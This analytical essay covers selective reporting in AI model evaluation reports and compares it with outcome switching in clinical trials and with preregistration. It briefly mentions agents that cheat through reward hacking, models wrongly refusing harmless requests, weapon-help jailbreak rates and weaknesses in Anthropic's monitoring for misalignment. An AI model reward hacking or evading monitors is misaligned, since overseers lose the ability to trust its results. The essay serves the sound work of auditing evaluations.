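The technical explanation is plausible because others had the same trouble. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the group leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers, for example because they need network access. It also reports that OpenAI used 477 tasks for its later GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic used all 500 for later releases, so developers could evidently fix the problem with enough work.

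The missing tasks probably make little difference. Leaving out the 16 tasks that Epoch AI omits would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. At most, a model would gain 3.2 points, if it solved every other task but none of the 16. That is unlikely, because at least one earlier run had correctly solved 11 of the 16 tasks. Still, a few points can matter when scores are close, and the best score on this benchmark rose by only six points in the six months before February 2026.

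### The two halves of BBQ

A developer could change the meaning of results on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, by leaving out half of the test. BBQ has 58,492 multiple-choice questions, each about a short scene involving people from different social groups. Half of the scenes are ambiguous. Suppose a young man and an elderly man attend a computer class, and the question is which of them struggled. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The disambiguated half adds the missing information. It might say that the young man couldn't find the power button, which makes him the right answer.

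The two halves catch opposite faults. A model that always answers "can't tell" gets 100% on the ambiguous half and 0% on the other. It shows no bias, but it is useless when the answer is in front of it. A model that always names someone fails the whole ambiguous half. Two invented models with less extreme habits show how the choice of half can change the winner:

| | Ambiguous half | Disambiguated half | Both halves |
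|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 98% | 70% | 84% |
| Confident model | 82% | 94% | 88% |

Each model's developer would look best by publishing only the score on one half of the benchmark, the ambiguous half for the cautious model and the other half for the confident model. A model that scored 98% on the ambiguous half could have an accuracy anywhere from 49% to 99% on the whole benchmark.

BBQ also has a bias score, which measures whether a model's answers lean towards stereotypes. In the disambiguated half it is

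s = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers that name someone) − 1,

which runs from −1, if every such answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, if every one follows it. For the ambiguous half, the benchmark's makers calculate s in the same way from that half's answers and multiply it by the share of questions the model got wrong. If the cautious model's mistakes all followed stereotypes, its s would be 1 but its ambiguous bias score would be only 0.02. That looks almost perfectly neutral, although it stands for nearly 600 stereotyped answers. A developer who publishes the accuracy next to the bias score lets readers see whether a low score comes from few mistakes or from mistakes that cancel out.

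The audits of model reports don't record whether a developer reported one half of BBQ or both. Kaiyom and colleagues give BBQ a single mark for each model, which distinguishes current models from outdated ones. Mamirov and colleagues include BBQ in one checklist item for all tests of fairness and bias. A developer could therefore get credit in either audit for reporting only one half. Anyone with access to the model could run the missing half, since the questions are public.

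### Changes from one report to the next

Comparing successive reports from one developer can reveal omissions that are not apparent in a single report. In an early example from the HELM Safety table, the three Claude 3 models had results on BBQ, on a set of red-teaming attacks, and on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that models may wrongly refuse. Their successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a result only on XSTest. Reuel and colleagues found that Meta's reporting on bias also became less specific, with strong results in the documents for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 but only vague remarks for its latest release.

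Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety work, criticized several developers' reports in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025). The post describes changes between Anthropic's reports on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, both from 2025. Epoch AI and the Future of Life Institute describe two more:

| Test | Earlier Anthropic report | Later Anthropic report |
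|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench, on biology research | Too easy to rule out dangerous ability (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Models are below the threshold (Claude 4) |
| Three simulated computer networks to attack | Passed two of three (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | "Generally higher performance" on all three (Claude Opus 4) |
| Four hacking puzzles on networks | Solved none (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Solved two (Claude Opus 4) |
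| Human uplift trial | Included (Claude 4) | Absent from the latest round of risk assessment by December 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 489 tasks (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | All 500 tasks (later releases) |

The LAB-Bench change is the hardest to defend. Anthropic had written that the test could no longer show that a model lacked dangerous abilities. In its next report, Anthropic included the results of its biology tests, including LAB-Bench, and cited the scores as being below its thresholds, but didn't mention its earlier judgment.

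Anthropic described Claude Opus 4's results on the simulated networks as "generally higher performance" instead of giving a count, although the same report gives an exact count for the four puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed two of the three networks, so the phrase could mean that Claude Opus 4 passed all three, or that it passed the same two and got further on the third. The missing count matters because Anthropic concluded that it had ruled out dangerous hacking abilities, which would be harder to accept if the model had passed all three.

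A human uplift trial compares how people do at a dangerous task, such as planning a biological weapon, with and without a model's help. These trials are slow and expensive, but they come closer to measuring real danger than a set of questions does. The Future of Life Institute lists the lack of such a trial among the areas where Anthropic had got worse, though Anthropic had no result to withhold if it didn't run one.

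The move to 500 coding tasks closed a gap, but the other changes left readers with less evidence or less explanation. These examples come from critics and trackers who noticed particular changes, so they can't show how often Anthropic adds or drops results overall.

How a developer runs a test can matter more than which parts it reports. On one subset of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet and 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR, an evaluation group, had measured 0.51 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet on the same subset. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills, then recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman says these examples are cherry-picked because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison.

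### The developers' reasons

Developers have good reasons to stop using some benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the flawed tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example because they expected a function name that the instructions never mentioned. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could recall details of some tasks or their solutions from training. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

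That explanation is public and detailed, so the decision isn't a silent omission. But the audit covered only tasks that a model had struggled with, and tests that wrongly accept bad solutions would mostly be among the tasks that the model passed. The evidence of memorized solutions partly makes up for this gap, since it gives readers a reason to distrust the high scores too.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, are broken. A developer that wants to keep its results meaningful may therefore have to change tests often, which makes its reports harder to compare. Running both the old and new tests for one release would help, even if the old scores came with a warning.

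Some benchmarks become less useful for comparing models because nearly every model does well on them. OpenAI wrote that one biology test was "reaching saturation", a point at which a higher score is little evidence of further progress. Dropping such a test is reasonable if the goal is to rank new models. But it can remove a useful safety warning, because readers may need to know that a model has a near-perfect score on a test of dangerous knowledge.

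Length also limits what developers include. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 has about 30 pages on alignment alone, and few people would read it if it also had a table for every language and category. Long tables can go outside the main document, however. Mamirov and colleagues recommend that developers also publish their documentation as data files, which could easily hold thousands of results. They also point out that detailed documentation takes staff time and can reveal trade secrets, that disclosure remains largely voluntary, and that developers face several competing standards, none of them authoritative.

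When developers withhold details for security reasons, readers must rely on outsiders who saw more, but the developer often controls what those outsiders may publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes terms that let outside testers publish freely only about independent tests on the released model. Testers need the company's approval to publish findings from before the release, and those findings may be redacted. OpenAI has the final say over which of the testers' findings appear in its system cards.

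In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was probably low. But examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### What independent trackers can repair

An independent tracker runs the same tests on many companies' models and publishes the results, so developers don't choose what gets reported. Kaiyom and colleagues filled the gaps in their own table this way, by running all five benchmarks on all 24 models. Their results still depended on which versions of the benchmarks they chose. For instance, their version of HarmBench had 321 requests, while the full benchmark has 510.

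The security company Gray Swan runs a larger and more current tracker, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models. The company promises to publish every result. In November 2026, attempts to get help from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% of the time for biological ones. If OpenAI published only the chemical result, a reader could look up the biological one in the tracker and see that the rate was about twice as high.

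An evaluator that publishes every result may still not run every test on every model. Gray Swan had chemical and biological results for 54 models, but results on reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task, for only 20. It had 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and nine for its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, though the reports on both came out the same day. These gaps may simply reflect limited time and money, but readers comparing two models still have to check that both have results for the same tests.

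The company keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. This protects against the memorization that spoiled SWE-bench Verified, but it also means outsiders can't check whether the items are fair or rerun part of the test. Trackers can have commercial interests too. Gray Swan's changelog for December 2, 2026 lists results for a model labelled Cygnet, apparently one of its own products. Gray Swan does publish a policy on independence and a way to report errors.

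Outsiders also can't measure some of what developers leave out. They have no access to models a company uses only internally, or to private results on versions it never released, such as the variants on Chatbot Arena. Reuel and colleagues point out that only developers can give reliable figures for the origin of their training data, the pay of the people who label it, or the full cost of training. And a tracker that tests a model after its release can't help people who have to decide about it on launch day.

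Trackers could, however, help show whether developers publish their results selectively. HELM Safety has scores for the combinations of model and benchmark that already had published results in 2024 and for those that didn't. If developers had mostly published their good results, their models should compare better with rivals on the published combinations than on the unpublished ones. The test would be weak because there are only 17 current results, and researchers would first have to remove those that came from the benchmarks' makers.

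## Outcome switching in clinical trials

Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from those specified in advance, without saying so. Researchers have measured it in clinical trials for more than twenty years by comparing trial reports with earlier plans. Readers often have such a plan for a clinical trial, but usually not for a model report.

An outcome is anything a trial measures to compare its groups of patients, such as deaths, pain or side effects. The primary outcome is the one researchers choose beforehand as the main test of the treatment, and they usually base the number of patients on it. The rest are secondary outcomes. Researchers list all the outcomes in a protocol, the detailed plan that an ethics committee approves before the trial starts. They also enter a summary in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. In 2005 a group of leading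 medical journals began requiring registration before the first patient joins, as a condition of publication. Registries keep the old versions of each entry, so an outsider can look up what the researchers planned before they had results.

### Checking a paper against its plan

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) describe a thorough version of this check in *COMPare*. For each trial, they looked for a protocol dated before the trial began. If none was public, they used the registry entry from that time. They listed every planned outcome and when it was to be measured, then searched the paper and its appendices for each one. They also listed outcomes in the paper that were not in the plan. If a paper declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported, because researchers often have good reasons to change a plan. Checking each trial took one to seven hours.

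One of the trials tested the drugs sofosbuvir and velpatasvir against hepatitis C, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) published it. The check gave these verdicts on five of its planned outcomes:

| Planned outcome | Result in the paper | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects that made patients stop treatment (primary) | 1 of 624 patients, given as a secondary outcome | Demoted |
| No detectable virus four weeks after treatment | Only results from the fourth week of treatment | Missing |
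| Virus below the detection limit during treatment, up to week 8 | Results for weeks 2 and 4 | Missing at the planned time, with two new times added |
| Change in the amount of virus since the start | Average amount at the start, but not afterwards | Missing |
| Treatment failure | None during treatment, one patient afterwards | Correct |

These discrepancies don't show that anyone hid a bad result. If only one patient in 624 stopped treatment because of side effects, the drugs were very well tolerated, so demoting that outcome can't have made them look better.

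### Study 329

Study 329 is the best known of the few trials in which outsiders have seen what the sponsoring company knew. SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline, tested the antidepressant paroxetine on 275 depressed children and teenagers. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, the drug failed the trial's requirements for both efficacy and safety. A writer at a medical communications company then drafted the paper from a summary of the final study report, with limited input from the academics who signed it. The paper, published in 2001, presented the trial as a success. SmithKline Beecham sent it to doctors who were already prescribing paroxetine to teenagers, a use regulators had not approved.

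In 2004 the New York State attorney general sued the company for consumer fraud, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* describes a later reanalysis by independent researchers, who had the original case forms for 34% of the participants. They found that the company had filed some side effects under milder names, such as "mood lability" for what they considered suicidal behaviour, and concluded that the trial had shown neither efficacy nor safety.

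Company documents also exposed problems with a trial of another antidepressant, citalopram, in young people. *Duty to Warn*, a paper on suicide warnings for antidepressants, describes two departures from the trial's plan. The protocol excluded patients if anyone learned which treatment they were getting, but the published analysis included eight such patients. The drug's advantage over placebo had a p-value of 0.038 with these patients and 0.052 without them, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The trial's publication also reported good results on secondary outcomes that were not in the plan and left out bad results on some that were. Choosing outcomes this way is very similar to reporting only a benchmark's best-scoring languages.

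Both cases are known from leaked or released company documents, so they are good evidence that favourable selection happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

### How often outcomes change

Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) made the first systematic measurement of outcome switching in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, using the confidential protocols of every randomized trial that two Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. They found publications for 102 of the trials, which had 3,736 outcomes in total. Of the 82 trials that named a primary outcome, 51 (62%) had added, dropped, promoted or demoted at least one by the time of publication. None of those papers mentioned a change to the protocol.

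Public registries later let anyone compare registered outcomes with published ones. In 2009 Mathieu and colleagues checked 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology from high-impact journals. Only 147 had registered a clear primary outcome before the trial ended, and 46 of those (31%) published a different one. Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015) break down these discrepancies in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*. In 22 trials the paper had a new primary outcome, and in 15 it omitted a registered one. Eight trials promoted a secondary outcome to primary, six demoted a primary one, and four changed the time of measurement. Some trials made more than one of these changes.

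Jones and colleagues reviewed 27 such studies, including this one. The median share of trials with a changed primary outcome was also 31%, but single studies ranged from 0% to 100%, partly because their methods differed. The median was 26% in the 18 studies where auditors compared the paper with the current registry entry, and 41% in the six that used outcomes registered before the trial began. This is probably because researchers often edit the registry afterwards to match their paper, which hides the switch from anyone who doesn't look up the old version.

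Newer figures are similar. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, from 2019, reports changes in 130 of 389 trials (33%). Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, cite a 2023 analysis of 89 articles that found a share of about a third for primary outcomes and 50% to 75% for secondary outcomes. Disclosure has hardly improved. In *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials*, the primary outcomes in 222 of 466 publications differed wholly or partly from the registered ones, and only four publications gave specific reasons.

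The measured rate of outcome switching depends heavily on what counts as a change. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) found switching in only 39 of 216 cancer drug trials (18%), and 19 of those cases were minor, such as a reworded outcome. Prieto and colleagues describe a 2024 study of stroke trials that counted every outcome, not just the primary ones, and found selective reporting in 72 of 82 trials.

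These audits don't support the impression Study 329 might give that companies are the main offenders. Nine studies in Jones and colleagues' review compared trials with and without industry funding. Eight found no significant difference in switching, and the ninth found less in industry-funded trials. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado also found less switching in commercially funded trials, perhaps because companies plan their trials more carefully or because they are less likely to publish trials with disappointing results.

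### Whether the changes favour significant results

These rates don't show why the outcomes changed. To find out whether researchers switched to outcomes with more favourable results, an auditor needs the results for both the old and the new outcome, but papers often omit the old outcome's results. Auditors usually check whether a change favoured statistical significance, for example by adding a significant primary outcome (p < 0.05) or dropping a non-significant one.

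Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud (2022), in *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, did this for 101 recent trials. Their result looks quite different from Mathieu and colleagues':

| | Trials with a changed primary outcome | Direction could be judged | Favoured significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 51 of 82 | 41 | 16, plus 11 with changes both ways |
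| Mathieu and colleagues | 46 of 147 | 23 | 19 |
| Pellat and colleagues | 23 of 101 | 16 | 6 |

If changes were equally likely to go either way, a split as lopsided towards significance as Mathieu and colleagues' 19 to 4 would occur in only about one in 770 samples. But Chan and colleagues' split was 16 to 14, excluding mixed cases, and Pellat and colleagues' was 6 to 10. Mathieu and colleagues also couldn't judge half of their 46 changes, so the share that favoured significance could be anywhere from 41% to 91%. Across eight studies that examined direction, Jones and colleagues found that a median of 50% of changes favoured significance. They consider this an underestimate because auditors couldn't judge many of the changes.

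Statistical significance is also an imperfect measure of which results researchers want. Finding no significant difference in side effects is usually favourable to the drug. Pellat and colleagues allowed for this by counting a new, non-significant safety outcome as favourable, but Chan and colleagues did not. A significant result can be unwelcome if it favours the rival treatment.

There is better evidence of selection in how fully papers report their outcomes. Chan and colleagues called an outcome fully reported if the paper gave enough data for other researchers to combine it with results from other trials. Within each trial, they compared the significant outcomes with the rest. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant measures of benefit (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.0). This would be the ratio if, for example, papers fully reported 71% of significant outcomes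 and 50% of the others. For measures of harm, the odds were 4.7 times as high (1.8 to 12.0). Because the comparisons were made within trials, carelessness could explain this pattern only if research teams were more careless with their non-significant results. However, only 50 trials contributed to the first figure and 18 to the second.

Chan and colleagues asked researchers why they had left out measures of benefit, and got reasons for 23 trials. The researchers cited a lack of statistical significance for seven trials, a lack of space for seven and a lack of clinical importance for seven. These answers are more direct evidence of motive than anything in the audits of safety benchmarks, though they come from a small minority of the trials. Of the 49 researchers who answered an initial question about unreported outcomes, 42 said they had none, although the documents for all 42 trials showed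 otherwise.

More recent studies differ on how common reporting bias is. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found suspected bias in 138 of 287 trials and found that significant outcomes were more than three times as likely to be reported. They also cite a review of 600 trials that rated only six as having a high risk of bias in the primary outcome. However, the reviewers could find a protocol or registry record for only 123 of the 600, and researchers who leave a clear record may well be more careful.

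There is very strong evidence that outcomes change, and good evidence that researchers report significant results more fully. It is much less certain that most switches of a primary outcome are attempts to get a better result.

### COMPare and the journals

The COMPare project tried to correct individual papers as they appeared. Goldacre and colleagues checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. All five journals were on a list of those endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline that requires authors to declare changes to outcomes. The team found discrepancies in 58 trials (87%) and sent the journal a letter about each:

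| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| NEJM | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
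| All five | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

The project's final table implies that 386 planned outcomes went unreported and shows that 365 new ones were silently added. Five more appeared under the wrong heading, for a total of 756 discrepancies. An earlier count, cited in *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* (Hopewell, Witt and colleagues, 2018), was 354 unreported and 357 added. After authors and editors had gone through the published coding sheets, the team acknowledged two errors.

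The journals objected on several grounds. Editors at *Annals* argued that plans can turn out to be wrong, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues replied that they objected only to undeclared changes. The *Annals* editors also considered registry entries too vague and outdated to use as a standard, and preferred protocols. But none of the five *Annals* trials had a publicly available pre-trial protocol. The journal had described one as available on request, but when the team asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential.

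*NEJM* and *JAMA* both said that they lacked the space to print every outcome, but the papers added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each, which weakens that explanation. *NEJM* also pointed out that any reader could compare a paper with its protocol and registry entry, though this can take up to seven hours. It told journalists that the team had made six errors on the hepatitis C trial. Goldacre and colleagues say that the editors were wrong on all six points, and that on one they had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after it.

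*JAMA* complained that the letters were repetitive and lacked detail. The team responded by listing every misreported outcome in its later letters, but *JAMA* published none of those letters. *The Lancet* published most of the letters the team sent it after an average delay of 150 days, although it gives readers only two weeks to submit one.

A 2019 companion paper by the same group reports that 20 trial teams replied to the 23 published letters. Eight acknowledged a specific discrepancy. Some of their explanations were unrelated to the results. One team had left an outcome out of its analysis plan by mistake, and another had incomplete data because blood samples had spoiled. Other explanations were less convincing. One team blamed the word limit for not fully describing two of its three primary outcomes, although its paper included 16 unplanned results.

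Peer reviewers may be responsible for some of the additions. Hopewell and colleagues surveyed authors from 258 trials, and 94 of them said that editors or reviewers had asked for extra analyses. Of those 94, 72 did not state in the paper that the analyses were unplanned. Only eight authors said that anyone had asked them to change or clarify a primary outcome.

COMPare counted each time of measurement as a separate outcome, as CONSORT requires. It therefore found 21 undeclared outcomes in a *BMJ* trial that measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years, out of 25 in that journal overall. The trial's authors objected that this exaggerated the problem. The rule makes sense, since researchers could otherwise report only the month with the best result, but the objection has some force, and totals like 365 shouldn't be read as 365 separate decisions.

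Goldacre and colleagues also chose not to comment on why outcomes had changed, and did not test whether the changes favoured significant results. Their figures measure omission and disclosure, as do most of the audits of AI benchmarks.

### How well the comparison fits benchmarks

Benchmark subsets, such as languages or prompt categories, are more like subgroups of patients in a trial than like trial outcomes. Outcomes are different measurements of the same patients, while subsets apply the same measurement to different prompts, much as a subgroup analysis might apply it only to women or people over 65. A closer match for outcome switching would be planning to report a model's refusal rate in a safety paper, then reporting a different score because it looked better. Still, researchers can choose subgroups or outcomes based on the results, and Prieto and colleagues treat both as selective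 reporting.

Trials usually have a public plan and benchmark tests usually don't, so it is harder to tell what safety researchers meant to report. But their omissions can be easier to see. Each trial has its own list of outcomes, so without a plan nobody would know that the hepatitis C researchers had meant to look for the virus four weeks after treatment. A benchmark has the same parts for everyone who uses it, so readers can spot a gap without a plan, as long as the paper names the parts it used.

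Omitting part of a benchmark is weaker evidence of selective reporting than omitting a planned outcome from a trial, because the researchers may never have intended to run the missing part. When a trial omits a planned outcome, the researchers have departed from their own plan and have often already collected the data.

Benchmarks also seldom have anything like a primary outcome. If trial researchers present a secondary outcome as their main result, an auditor can show this by checking the protocol. Safety researchers can lead with the score for English, or for violent crime, without breaking any commitment. Either the score on the whole benchmark or the score in the weakest language could be the primary result, so authors would have to say beforehand which they meant.

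Even a named primary result leaves researchers some freedom if its definition is loose. Prieto and colleagues describe a reanalysis of one trial using eight definitions of bleeding, in which the odds ratio ranged from 0.23, a large effect, to 0.94, almost none. "Attack success rate" could hide a similar choice, since benchmarks define it differently.

The biggest advantage of benchmarks over trials is that outsiders can often get the missing results. Mathieu and colleagues couldn't judge the direction of half the changes they found, and repeating a trial to fill in one outcome is impractical because it would take years and need new patients. Establishing what had happened in Study 329 took a lawsuit and access to old case forms. If a safety paper leaves out five languages, an outsider with the same model and prompts can test them.

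The 31% figure can't be applied to benchmarks because it is the share of trials that departed from a registered plan, and most safety papers have no such plan. The researchers' denials are more relevant. In the Danish study, 42 of the 49 trial researchers wrongly denied leaving out results, even though their protocols were on file, so an auditor who asks safety researchers the same question should expect some wrong answers.

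## Registering an evaluation before it is run

Before they know the results, researchers who preregister a study file a time-stamped record of what they will measure and report. Readers of safety benchmark results usually lack a statement of which languages, splits and categories the researchers planned to report, and preregistration would give them one. Medicine and psychology have used preregistration long enough to provide some evidence of its effects.

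### Results before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did. All of the later teams and none of the earlier ones had registered their outcomes before publication.

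Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If those teams had been free to present that outcome as their main result, researchers could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%), about the same share as before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations for the drop in positive results. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones (64% against 60%), so tougher comparisons don't explain it. Most of the later trials had industry support, which should have made positive results more likely. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. The switch to registration came in 2000, so any other change around then could have produced the same pattern, and the researchers don't claim that registration caused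 it.

In their table of trials, 18 of the 25 later trials had their first funding before 2000, when the registry opened, so those teams must have registered partway through. Registering late could still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end, but it is a weaker commitment than registering before the first patient joins. Success is also fairly rare in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33 of 120 (28%).

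Psychology has a stricter version called a Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone has results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but in only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. The format stops authors from dropping a disappointing result and journals from rejecting a paper because of it. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, in which case some of the gap would not be due to bias.

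Registering a plan seems to have less effect when the journal hasn't agreed in advance to publish the results. Across 193 pairs of similar psychology studies, 69% of results were positive with preregistration and 68% without. In clinical trials, about a third of papers depart from the registered primary outcome. A plan probably has little effect unless an editor, reviewer or reader compares it with the paper.

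### PREP-Eval, step by step

Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026), in *PREP-Eval*, adapt preregistration to AI evaluations of all kinds. Their protocol has six phases:

1. **Goals.** The team writes down why it is running the evaluation, what would count as success, and what resources and risks it has.
2. **Design.** It chooses its benchmarks or other methods, gives a better reason than popularity, and specifies the analysis.
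3. **Plan.** It adds a timetable, circulates a draft, and submits everything written so far to a time-stamped repository.
4. **Data collection.** It can run a small pilot, recording any changes that follow, and then runs the full test.
5. **Analysis.** It explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and checks the results. It may revise the analysis, but has to record why.
6. **Conclusions.** It writes a final report that explains every departure from the plan, and files the report alongside the original.

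The time stamp covers the first three phases. The team records later changes as they happen and explains them again at the end. Carro and colleagues consider departures from the plan acceptable as long as the team explains them. The team can make the plan public, or show it only to a review board if the details are sensitive.

The protocol leaves room for selective reporting of subsets because it has teams define exclusion criteria in phase 5, after they have looked at the data. These criteria belong in the time-stamped plan. Otherwise, a team that first noticed faults in its Telugu translations in phase 5 could drop Telugu and still follow the protocol, provided it recorded the decision.

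Carro and colleagues also think the protocol is a poor fit for routine evaluations with standard methods. But authors who run a well-known benchmark can still choose which parts to report. A plan for such a run needn't go through six phases and could fit on one page.

### A plan for a multilingual safety test

Such a page might look like this for the invented benchmark of harmful requests in ten languages, five categories and two splits:

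| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings and dates of access |
| Split | Test split only. The team may tune on the practice split but won't report it as a result |
| Languages | All ten |
| Categories | All five |
| Primary score | Refusal rate in the weakest language. Odd-numbered requests decide which language that is, and even-numbered requests supply the score |
| Other scores | The mean over ten languages, and a table of all 50 combinations of language and category |
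| Judge | A named model and its full instructions, with native speakers checking 50 answers per language |
| Faulty translations | Native speakers check them before the run. A request that fails in one language comes out of all ten |
| Failed responses | One retry with the same settings. After that the item counts as missing |
| Missing items | The team reports the number in each language. Above 5%, it gives the range of possible scores and keeps the language in |
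| Earlier runs | Every previous run of this model on any part of the test split |
| Changes | A dated log, published with the results |

The invented model's primary score would be about 70%. If its developers opened their paper with 94% for English, anyone who had read the plan would notice that this was not the primary score. Finding the weakest language on one half of the benchmark and scoring it on the other keeps bad luck from exaggerating the weakness. A team making a claim about ordinary use could reasonably choose the mean as its primary score instead, as long as it did so before the run.

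A team that can test only three languages could name them and give its reasons, or draw them at random. With a random draw, an author could try different seeds until one left out a language they wanted to avoid, such as Telugu. The team could avoid suspicion by taking the seed from a public lottery held after the registration date.

The row for earlier runs follows a template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026). Researchers use the template to record how many prompts they tried during development, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Vaccaro shows why this matters with a simulated study of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number seen just before. Across 2,430 reasonable ways of running the experiment, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have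 reported humanlike anchoring in three models from different companies, and readers would have had reason to think the result was carefully checked.

### Waiting for the next model

Researchers register a clinical trial before its data exist, so they can't fit the plan to the results. With a language model that is already available, anyone can run the test first and write the plan afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the whole procedure and then running it on the first eligible model released after registration.

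They designed this for research that uses a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to label documents. A researcher can reword the instructions until the labels support the desired conclusion. This is a form of p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until a result looks significant. They used two tasks with known answers to measure how often such manipulation still works on a different model. In one, models judged which of 100 peer reviews were written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before public chatbots, so the right answer was presumably none, and a manipulation counted as successful if the model labelled at least 3% as AI. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days to choose the day with fewer calories. The second day was actually lower about half the time, and a manipulation counted as successful if the model chose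 it at least 53% of the time.

Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations, which varied the wording, the settings and the number of items per prompt, on 20 models from four companies. Whenever a configuration produced a false result, they checked whether it did so again on the next model to be released. The last row of this table is a fresh count from their full results:

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
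|---|---|---|
| Manipulations that worked on one model | 23 | 44 |
| Failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5–87.5% | 58.2–83.7% |
| Worked again on the next model | 26.1% | 27.3% |
| False results among all valid tests | 23 of 197 (11.7%) | 44 of 184 (23.9%) |

The protocol blocked nearly three-quarters of the manipulations in each task, but the last two rows suggest different reasons. With the food diaries, a configuration that had worked once was hardly more likely than any other to work on the next model, so most of those successes were probably luck. A model that answered at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. With the peer reviews, a configuration that had worked once was more than twice as likely as average to work again, so some of those manipulations exploited something the models had in common.

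The researchers followed their own advice and registered their plan on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had produced false results on the model released just before the registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 97%.

All seven came from GPT 5.4, a recent release that wasn't on the plan's list of earlier models. Thomas and colleagues disclose this departure. Their table shows that all five successful configurations fail on Grok 4.20 when they start from GPT 5.3 Chat, the previous release, so the departure didn't make the result look better.

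The protocol still blocks at least 60% of manipulations when a researcher tries to game it by registering whichever configuration has worked best so far. It blocks at least 50% when only one company's models are eligible, though those samples are small. In the food diary task, real effects appeared on the next model about as often as in a repeat test on the same model. The wait for a new model is short, with a median of about ten days between releases.

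A team with a new safety method could use the same approach by registering its languages and categories, then testing the method on the next suitable open model. This doesn't work for a model report, which has to cover the developer's own model.

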